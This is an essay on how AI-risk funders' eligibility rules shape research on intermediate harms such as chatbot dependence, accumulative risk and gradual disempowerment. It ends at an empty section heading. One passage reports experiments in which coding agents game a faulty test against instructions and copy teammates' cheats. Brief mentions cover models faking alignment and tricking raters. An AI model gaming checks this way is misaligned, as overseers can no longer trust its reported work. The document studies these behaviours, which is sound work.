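# How funder eligibility rules shape which intermediate AI harms get studied

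## What are intermediate AI harms, and how does research on them get funded?

Much independent research on AI harms depends on grants. Funders publish eligibility rules that set out which subjects, methods or applicants they will consider. Some of the richest funders want work relevant to a worldwide disaster, while others pay for work on harms that people suffer now, such as biased hiring software. Intermediate harms spread wider or last longer than a single incident but stop well short of disaster. It is an open question whether the wording of funders' rules leaves these harms under-studied.

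Suppose a psychologist wants to spend four years following 2,000 adults who talk to a chatbot every day, to learn whether they come to depend on it and whether those who do lose friends or stop trusting their own judgment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues report a shorter study, a longitudinal randomized trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. It lasted four weeks, which is too short to show how daily chatbot use affects people over years.

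Quite a few funders name the subject, but their terms limit which longer studies they could pay for. *Research on Chatbots and their Usage* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists "behavioral dependency" and long-term patterns of use among its interests. The notice provides no money of its own, so applicants have to go through a general announcement and fit the health remit of one of the institutes. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million, but only for research on ages 13 to 17. The Huo Family Foundation's *Science Programme 2026 Funding Round* covers chatbots, but only for ages up to 24. A Swiss call for a study of companion bots, listed in the University of St.Gallen's *TA-SWISS* entry, allowed 15 to 18 months and at most 160,000 Swiss francs.

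Some related projects already have funding. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded researchers at Trinity College Dublin to study AI companions and their risks, as Engineers Ireland and RTÉ reported. OpenAI gave $100,000 to two academics at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2026) who study people in love with AI. But the psychologist will struggle to find a funder for a four-year study of adults of all ages. In these examples, the obstacle is the funder's limit on participants' ages or project length, or its health remit, rather than the severity of the harm.

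### What counts as intermediate

*Intermediate harm* has no settled definition. Here it means AI harm that is wider or longer-lasting than a single incident but short of global catastrophe. A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that does severe damage worldwide, and *existential risk* is the subset that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Several funders also use *transformative AI* as a threshold, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

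Intermediate harm can grow in two ways. *Accumulating harm* grows through many small effects, none of them decisive alone. Dependence on chatbots would be a case, if millions of people each handed over a little of their judgment. *Escalating harm* starts small and triggers larger harm through a chain of causes, as when a faked recording sets off a riot and the riot brings down a government. (Some theorists hold that accumulation could end in catastrophe, which would make "intermediate" a stage and not a size.)

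The boundaries of intermediate harms are unclear because a harm's size depends on whether one measures it per person or in total. One user's dependence on AI is a personal problem, but dependence among a hundred million users might change how a society thinks. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about how much harm the same proposal concerns if one considers the typical case and the other considers the total.

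### Why "near-term" and "long-term" do not settle it

People in the field more often sort research by time. They tend to call AI ethics research "near-term" and AI safety research "long-term". AI ethics research covers bias, rights and other social harms, while AI safety research covers advanced systems that are dangerous or misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend). The two communities overlap, and the labels fit them badly.

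Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart and found four different questions inside them:

- *Capabilities*: does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- *Impacts*: does it concern effects on society now or much further in the future?
- *Certainty*: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- *Extremity*: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

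Each is a matter of degree, and writers shift from one to another. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by date (society faces them today) and long-term issues by capability (they arise, or grow much worse, once AI is far more advanced). Such shifts can undermine an argument. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But as two critics replied, Bostrom's case never depended on such AI arriving soon, so the survey did not address the real disagreement, which was about whether work on the problem today is important and feasible.

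The chatbot study gets an unusual mix of answers to the four questions. It concerns today's systems but effects that take years. The evidence is partial, and the harm may be modest for each person but very widespread. Prunkl and Whittlestone were particularly worried about such long-term effects of current AI, including lasting inequality from unjust algorithms and slow changes in privacy norms. They wrote that the two-way split "may have led" researchers to neglect impacts in between. They based this suspicion on their own judgment as people who know the field and on an earlier paper by the legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues, and did not count publications or grants.

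This vocabulary applies to funding in one case. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving and now the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, wrote in 2016 that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply. This preference concerns how extreme the effects are and doesn't specify when they would occur.

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Baum, 2020), lists six ways to distinguish near-, medium- and long-term AI: by calendar time, feasibility, certainty, capability, size of impacts and urgency. Baum uses "medium term" and "intermediate term" interchangeably and doubts that any one definition is correct for all purposes. In this paper, he defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI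 as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as whatever comes between.

Baum then asks who would care about the medium term. "Presentists" value problems that are certain, tractable and urgent, while "futurists" value extreme capabilities and consequences. The medium term might appeal to both groups, which Baum calls the medium-term AI hypothesis. Or it might fall into a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum sketches both possibilities as curves and says clearly that they are illustrations. Baum didn't survey anyone to draw them, and left it to others to study what people in each group think.

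The dead zone is the closest this literature comes to the idea that some research fits no funder's remit, but it concerns researchers' interests. Baum also reports an alternative explanation from Parson and colleagues, that academic disciplines and their methods may steer people towards the near or the long term. If so, a funder could rewrite all its rules and still receive few proposals about the medium term.

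Baum's term "medium-term AI" refers to a period of technological development, not to a kind of harm. Chatbots that already exist can do intermediate harm. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from 2026, the head of that programme writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The medium term, defined by capability, would then be very short, but habits and institutions would presumably still decay at their own pace.

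### How a grant is made

A large funder first chooses *cause areas*, problems to which it assigns a budget, staff and goals. Within a cause area, staff either look for people to fund or publish a *request for proposals*, a public call for applications on stated subjects.

The AI governance call in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026, followed a common sequence. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, a form meant to take no more than an hour. If staff liked it, they usually asked for a full proposal, which was two to six hours' work. If they also liked the proposal, a grant investigator examined it further. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then approve or decline the grant, and an outside funding partner carries out legal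 checks and pays it.

Funders give money as a *project grant*, for defined work, or as *general support*, which an organisation may spend on any of its work. General support lets a group study a harm that isn't listed in any call for proposals. Coefficient Giving holds requests for general support to a higher standard and wants a record of success. Other funders give it freely, though not always to researchers. In the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), 163 non-profits share $50 million in unrestricted grants, and the fund's priorities are community services, arts and local journalism.

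A project can fail at any of these steps, and the early ones probably matter most. If no funder has a cause area that covers the harm, no one issues a call for proposals. If staff find their own grantees, as Coefficient Giving says it does in most cases, a researcher they don't know of may not get a first conversation. An expression of interest can be rejected within a week, and according to the governance call, most applicants would get no feedback, so they would not learn whether the subject or the plan was the problem. Projects rarely fail late in the process, and more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved received money.

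Some researchers read the eligibility rules and decide not to apply. Some funders encourage this self-screening. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, from a coalition of American foundations, links to a tool that applicants can use to check their eligibility before they start. A researcher who stops there saves a week of work but does not appear in any list of grants or rejections. Eligibility rules could shape research most at this step, which is also the hardest to observe.

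Limited budgets also keep research from being funded. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) drew more than 1,000 applications for at most $2 million. If every award had been $100,000, the size of the Missouri grant, the budget would have covered 20 awards, or fewer than one application in fifty. Nearly all eligible applicants would still have been rejected, so a project's lack of a grant is weak evidence that eligibility rules excluded it.

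### Who pays

Four types of funder are common. Catastrophic-risk philanthropies, such as Coefficient Giving, fund work to prevent worldwide disasters. Social-justice and democracy foundations focus on work, rights, culture and who gets a say; the MacArthur Foundation and nine others formed Humanity AI to address these concerns. Governments fund academics through bodies like NIH and also run their own institutes, including AISI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported new money for AISI in October 2026. Company-linked funders are backed by the firms that build the systems under study. One example is the fund described in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

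| Type of funder | Example | One figure for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | On track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Social-justice and democracy foundations | Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation | $500 million over five years |
| Governments | AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News | An additional £120 million |
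| Company-linked funders | Anthropic | $200 million for research on AI's economic effects |

These figures give only a rough sense of scale, and none of them measures spending on intermediate harm. One covers a year and another covers five. The British sum goes to an institute that tests models itself, and much of Humanity AI's money will go to advocacy and community work.

### Severity, relevance and method

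Eligibility rules differ in what they test. Under a *severity rule*, the funder asks how large the harm under study is. Under a *relevance rule*, the funder asks whether the work bears on a stated harm, so a study of a lesser harm can qualify if it helps with the greater one. Under a *method rule*, the funder asks what kind of work it is, whatever the harm. The difference is practical. An applicant can redesign a study to satisfy a method rule and can argue a way past a relevance rule, but someone who fails a severity rule has to study something else. (Calls also carry plain limits on age group, country or type of applicant.)

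Real rules don't always fit one kind. Coefficient Giving excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", which is a relevance rule. In the next sentence, it restated the rule as a search for proposals on AI impacts "on the scale of" transformative AI, which sounds much more like a severity rule. The chatbot study might qualify under the first wording but plainly fails under the second.

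In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) made the kind of argument the psychologist would need. They held that the AI of their day posed no existential risk but raised problems that could later bear on one. They suggested that some safety fixes might carry over to stronger systems, and that fairness and accountability might become matters of survival once AI had enough influence, much as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public. They also listed "human enfeeblement" among hazardous social conditions, which the psychologist could cite. But a determined applicant can connect almost any harm to catastrophe, so the strictness of a relevance rule depends on how long a chain of reasoning the reviewers will accept, and applicants cannot tell that from the written rule.

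Funders also differ in how severe a harm must be before they fund work on it. In a separate call for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, Coefficient Giving prioritised high-stakes decisions but expected only a minority of projects to focus directly on global catastrophic risks. AISI's 2024 systemic safety programme aimed to address critical risks "before they become severe harms", which invites work on harms that are still small.

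A funder's rules about method can exclude a project even when the funder is interested in its subject. Humanity AI does not fund "research-only" efforts, meaning work that is mainly research and does not advance community leadership and action. A university's cohort study would therefore be ineligible even if dependence on chatbots were the coalition's chief concern. In 2026 Anthropic opened a $5 million programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and its example topics include "harmful emotional dependence", according to ICTworks, a site about technology and development. However, the money is for open-source evaluations, which test how a model behaves in conversation. The psychologist could build a test of whether a chatbot encourages dependence and have a fair chance of a grant, but would still need another funder for the four-year study of 2,000 people.

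## How could lesser harms accumulate or escalate into large ones?

Under a relevance rule, the psychologist with the chatbot study would have to explain how dependence on chatbots could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a theory of how lesser harms might do so.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. According to the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event. The stock example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a serious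 problem. She argues that most writing on existential risk assumes the decisive hypothesis and treats surveillance, manipulation or lost jobs as a separate, lesser subject. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, those lesser harms can contribute to the catastrophe.

### From small disruptions to collapse

The argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It has four steps:

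1. Many different AI systems cause local disturbances, such as a faulty trading decision or a wave of faked videos.
2. The disturbances spread along the links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. They amplify one another. In an error cascade, one system's faulty output becomes another's input. In a feedback loop, an effect comes back to strengthen its cause, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it.
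4. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself. Past a critical threshold, even a modest shock can bring about a sudden collapse, much as a glass shatters under rising pressure.

In this theory, harm therefore accumulates first, and then the trigger makes it escalate. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where any threshold lies, and her diagram of the two paths has no units of time.

Her hypothetical scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust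 hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger is a weak point in this scenario. In the theory, a modest shock is enough to bring down a weakened world, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. Isolating the effect of accumulation would require comparing two worlds that suffer the same attack, one with sound institutions and one without. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and assigns it no probabilities.

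Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the speed of that disruption doesn't show that recovery would fail, which is what the objection is about. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. That research programme is sensible, but the hypothesis will be hard to test until someone carries it out.

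### Must a catastrophe be a single moment?

Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, takes the contrary view. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he writes that he uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad overall. He holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than this suggests. Ord is defining the word, whereas Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about causes. A slow process can still end at a definite moment, as slow poisoning does in death and Kasirzadeh's scenario does in collapse. Ord also accepts that a global catastrophe can build up slowly. He describes climate change as the combined small effects of everyone's choices, but Kasirzadeh notes that nobody had made that point about existential risk from AI.

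They would disagree more about a loss that no single event marks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going, with no realistic means of getting it back. This could come about through gradual institutional change while people remained numerous and prosperous. There might be a last day on which recovery was still possible, and Ord could call that day decisive, but people might not notice it passing. So one can accept his definition and still think that researchers should study the years before that day, and an applicant who has to satisfy a relevance rule needs only this weaker claim.

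### A small error rate, repeated

Small failures can add up if nobody repairs them. Suppose a welfare office keeps a file on each claimant, and an AI system reads and updates the file at every decision. All files start out correct, but each decision has a 1% chance of making a correct file wrong, and later decisions rely on the file, including any errors. Without repairs, the expected share of wrong files after *n* decisions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 decisions.

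If staff repair a fraction *r* of the wrong files at each decision, and *w* is the share of wrong files before a decision, the share afterwards is (1 − *r*)*w* + 0.01(1 − *w*). In the long run, the share settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + *r*).

| Wrong files repaired at each decision | Wrong after 10 decisions | Wrong after 100 | Wrong after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
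| 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The AI system is equally accurate in every row. The alarming result in the top row comes from the assumption that errors stay in the file. With 10% repair, the share of wrong files never rises much above 9%, however long the office runs.

The example also suggests how a threshold could arise. If experienced staff leave, or errors arrive faster than the staff can check them, the office moves from the bottom row towards the top one, even if the AI system gets no worse.

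### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect society's capacity for repair to weaken. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that replaces people could remove it.

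Firms now need people both as workers and as customers. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff lose out to firms that don't. Wages fall, and so does most people's power as consumers. Output could still grow quickly while less and less of it reflected what people want.

The spread of harmful ideologies has had a natural limit, because ideas need people to spread them and communities whose beliefs ruin them tend to lose out to others. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology no longer depends on the survival of its human followers. AI could also produce new, more persuasive ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

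States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and those people can refuse orders or revolt. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue but change very little.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to repair a failing one only shifts the burden onto the healthy one. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich on AI could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

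The argument doesn't require an AI system to seize power or disobey anyone, and it doesn't depend on Kasirzadeh's trigger and collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a process that involves many agents and no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, and a worse one, in which they can't meet basic needs. Their case rests on economic and historical reasoning. They have no measurements of lost influence and say researchers should develop them.

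### Would people let it happen?

In his rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts parts of the argument but doubts that all humans would lose power. Wages may vanish, he writes, but people will still own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He argues that this would concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. The heads of leading states and AI companies are also few enough to strike a deal, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them unless the AI was misaligned. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

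*Gradual Disempowerment* partly addresses the point about capital by citing the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs. But Davidson is right that the paper barely explains how a president or a chief executive would lose control of obedient machines. Much of the argument still holds despite his objection, because he finds it plausible that nearly everyone would lose influence to a small elite, which would be an enormous harm.

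Davidson's case for delay is weaker. He suggests leaving the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment may damage the means by which societies correct their course. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority. Even if Davidson is right that policy can wait, some research can't, because nobody can go back and collect ten years of observations once the problem has become obvious.

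In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that in the accounts given by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group, feedback only makes the risks worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change their direction. Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for local recoveries and Kulveit's group explains why resistance might fail. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends on that. He also expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could provoke major social conflict, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

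### Lessons from social media

These arguments all concern whole societies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) applies similar reasoning to everyday use of AI, mostly chatbots. The US Army helped fund this position paper.

In one hypothetical case, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but together the replies can do harm in several ways. Repetition can make an interpretation seem more credible. Order matters too, because a request for personal details is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. If the assistant has memory, it can carry a mistaken assumption into the next session. Each reply also influences the user's next question, which then influences the next reply.

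Social media offers precedents for this kind of escalation. Brady and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Checking individual posts would miss this pattern. Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could strengthen such feedback loops because they write a new reply for each user, while a feed mainly chooses among existing posts.

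Li and colleagues give three reasons why harms that accumulate are less visible than catastrophes or single incidents. No striking event draws attention to them. Their causes are hard to establish, since loneliness may lead a person to use a chatbot more rather than result from that use. They are also harder to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, whereas a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to underestimate such harms "trajectory neglect".

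The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. It offers the comparison as a way to identify mechanisms to investigate, not as proof that repeated use is harmful. Whether researchers neglect these harms is a separate empirical question.

The studies it cites have mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues reported that three weeks with an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In the four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, however, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so it may not have been the cause. Averages can also mislead because people differ. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use went with better moods in some adolescents,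 worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest.

### An experiment on escalation

Groups of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, are easier to experiment on than societies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to report an impossible task.

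Only 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests.

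Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds where the honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings.

Correction after the fact worked less well. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats cheated anyway. Correction clearly helps here, but an error is harder to undo once others have seen it.

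These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments show a small fault spreading, but the last cheat was no more serious than the first. The harm would escalate only if the bad code caused something worse, such as the failure of a payment system, and Vaid did not test that.

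### What research on such harms requires

Studies of accumulating harm have to last a long time. In the welfare office, 10% of files are wrong after 10 decisions with no repair, and 9% with 1% repair. After 300 decisions, the figures are 95% and 50%. A short study of people could miss a similar difference. Li and colleagues ask for measurements before use begins, repeated assessments, and follow-up after the sessions end. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-running studies might detect gradual disempowerment before its worst effects, once researchers have defined it more clearly.

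Researchers also need data on AI systems in actual use, because memory settings and hidden instructions can change how the same model behaves from one session to the next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated the problematic conversations more favourably than average.

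Privacy restrictions confined even this study to single conversations, so it could not follow people over time and measured mainly the potential for harm. Its authors don't know what caused the increase. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which holds the data, and outside researchers would need a company's permission to run a similar study. Li and colleagues want independent researchers to have access under proper safeguards, but they warn that tracking people's conversations for safety could become a form of surveillance.

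Finally, the work needs several disciplines. Kulveit and colleagues name economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and the study of complex systems, among others. Their proposed measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Each of these can rise for harmless reasons. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may just be better run, and Kulveit and colleagues list what distinguishes helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open question.

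## What do funders of catastrophic-risk research accept and refuse?

Research on accumulating harm tends to need years of data on people and institutions, but the richest funders of work on AI risk often publish their terms in calls that are open for only a few months. Eight such calls from 2024 to 2026 show what these funders would consider, and all eight deadlines had passed by December 2026. A subject can therefore lose its funder when a call closes, even if no one decided against it.

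### Governance research

Coefficient Giving's AI governance call was open by October 2024 and closed in January 2026. It covered six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, AI companies' policies, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis, including forecasts and studies of how a catastrophe might happen. Staff would also consider exceptional projects outside these areas if they helped mitigate catastrophic risks.

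The call excluded governance work unless it was likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risk, but its examples suggest a fairly broad idea of relevance. They include a database of AI incidents, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, and online tools that show what current models can do. Most entries in an incident database describe harms far less severe than a catastrophe, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match. Because eligibility depends on relevance rather than severity, an applicant can argue that recording small failures helps prevent a large one, for instance by showing that the same fault recurs in increasingly powerful systems.

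Applicants have to give a plausible account, early on, of how their project would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. Staff judged the first short form mainly on this account, called a *theory of change*, and on the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. A team proposing a database to help victims claim compensation would therefore probably fail, while a team proposing the same database to give early warning of dangerous failures would have a chance.

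An incident database is better suited to escalating harm than to accumulating harm, because escalation usually begins with an event that somebody can date and describe, and accumulation may not produce one. A historian might have had a better chance of funding, because the call welcomed case studies of past efforts to manage dangerous or fast-moving technology. A study of how regulators missed a slow industrial harm could have qualified if it held lessons for transformative AI.

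Severity still mattered, though less explicitly. Staff wanted applicants who were "scope sensitive", meaning they give due weight to the size of an effect. Coefficient Giving also conceded that many projects in the six areas might improve outcomes as society adopts AI more widely, but said it was focused on potential catastrophes. Much research on intermediate harm fits its description of the projects outside that focus. Little of this research would have qualified under the call's stricter wording, which referred to impacts on the scale of transformative AI.

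Other terms had nothing to do with harm. Coefficient Giving typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and suggested that applicants with smaller projects look elsewhere first. In October 2024, when applications overwhelmed its staff, it raised the bar without changing the list of eligible subjects, and warned that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have invited to the next stage. When it closed the call, Coefficient Giving moved staff towards finding important gaps themselves. It said more governance calls were likely but gave no date.

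### Technical research

Coefficient Giving had about $40 million to spend over five months through its call for technical safety research, which closed on 15 April 2025, and substantially more if the proposals were good enough. Staff listed 21 research areas in five groups, starred eight favourites, and marked three others as topics they would hold to a high bar.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | A typical question |
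|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Can testers find inputs that make a model break its safety rules? |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | When does a model pretend to share its trainers' goals? |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Can a model's internal activity reveal that it is about to do harm? |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | How likely is a failure too rare to appear in tests? |
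| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Which risks will very powerful AI bring? |

Two scenarios guided the choice of areas, and staff warned that they might ask applicants to explain how their work relates to these scenarios. In one, AI agents near human level can do most knowledge work within a few years and gain influence in business, government or the military, but have goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, AI far exceeds human level, and safety methods that rely on people being able to check it stop working.

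Both scenarios are about what an AI system is trying to do, so the 21 areas concern models rather than the people who use them. None covers growing dependence on chatbots, the loss of skills in a workforce, errors that build up in an agency's files, declining trust in the news, or the slow transfer of decisions from people to machines. The nearest areas cover AI that tricks its human raters into giving it high scores and misbehaviour that arises in ordinary use. A researcher could perhaps study flattery under one of these, but as a fault in training rather than a cause of loneliness.

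One of the starred areas covers methods for estimating the probability of egregious misbehaviour so rare that testers may never see it. Accumulating harm is mild and frequent, like the errors in the welfare office, so a model could pass every test for rare disasters and still cause it. Theoretical work like Kasirzadeh's might have fitted the area on conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI, but that area was one of the three with a high bar.

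None of this amounts to a severity rule. Staff expected to fund some research outside the list. They also said that the list leaned towards areas their evaluators knew and was not meant to name the objectively most important problems. The evaluators' expertise may therefore explain a missing subject just as well as a view about which harms matter. A call for technical research would also be expected to leave out sociology, though the omission matters more if no other part of the organisation funds such work.

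### Harms short of catastrophe

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth did not consider that AI might transform the world. Its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* offered $10 million to $30 million to begin filling this gap. Even the upper figure is at most about 3% of what the organisation expected to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year.

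The call set both a minimum and a maximum severity, seeking work on outcomes "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". Mousa (2026), who announced the call under the same title on 19 June, directed work mainly about catastrophe to a separate fund, Navigating Transformative AI. The call also excluded projects that use AI directly in health, education or farming, which Coefficient Giving supports through its regular grants.

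One of the scenarios in the call describes a clear case of escalating harm. AI takes over the call-centre and software work that rich countries now buy from poorer ones. Those countries lose a familiar route to growth, their revenue from taxes on labour shrinks, and their health and welfare systems weaken. The example projects follow such effects closely:

- *Under $100,000*: a map of the occupations that AI threatens in low- and middle-income countries, with methods adapted to informal work.
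- *$100,000 to $1 million*: a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on income, hours and employment in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation, or a study of how governments could raise money as labour taxes decline.
- *Over $1 million*: help for regulators who oversee AI-driven finance, gig platforms and automated hiring, or a team inside a government to redesign cash transfers.

Automated hiring is a standard subject of AI ethics research, but an applicant to the governance call would have had to link it to a catastrophe. Here, Coefficient Giving instead asked whom the work would help, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. It expected poorer countries to be especially vulnerable but also accepted work on rich countries.

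The floor depends on the word "discontinuous", which the call doesn't define. A strict reading excludes harm that grows steadily, like the unrepaired errors in the welfare office. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden collapse, but one large enough to count as a catastrophe, which would belong to the other fund. The slow years before it, when research would be most useful, are neither discontinuous nor yet catastrophic. A looser reading is possible, since a quarterly tracker is meant to follow gradual change. Staff may have cared only that AI transform the world drastically, not that each harm arrive suddenly.

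The call was also limited to effects on health and economic prosperity. Loneliness can reasonably be counted as a health problem, but an applicant studying lost trust in elections would have to argue that it makes people sicker or poorer.

For many academics, though, the terms for research were probably the greater obstacle. Coefficient Giving said it was very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, such as being very likely to inform a particular person or body facing a high-stakes decision. It was more interested in getting people to work on important parts of the problem than in paying for academic papers specified in advance. Grants would last up to two years by default, and those for a discrete project would not be renewable.

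The four-year chatbot study fits these terms poorly. It is too long, and the psychologist has to fix much of its design at the start. It may also be hard to name a decision that the results will inform before there are any. Any study that tests whether a suspected harm exists has this last difficulty, whatever the size of the harm.

### Systems of many agents

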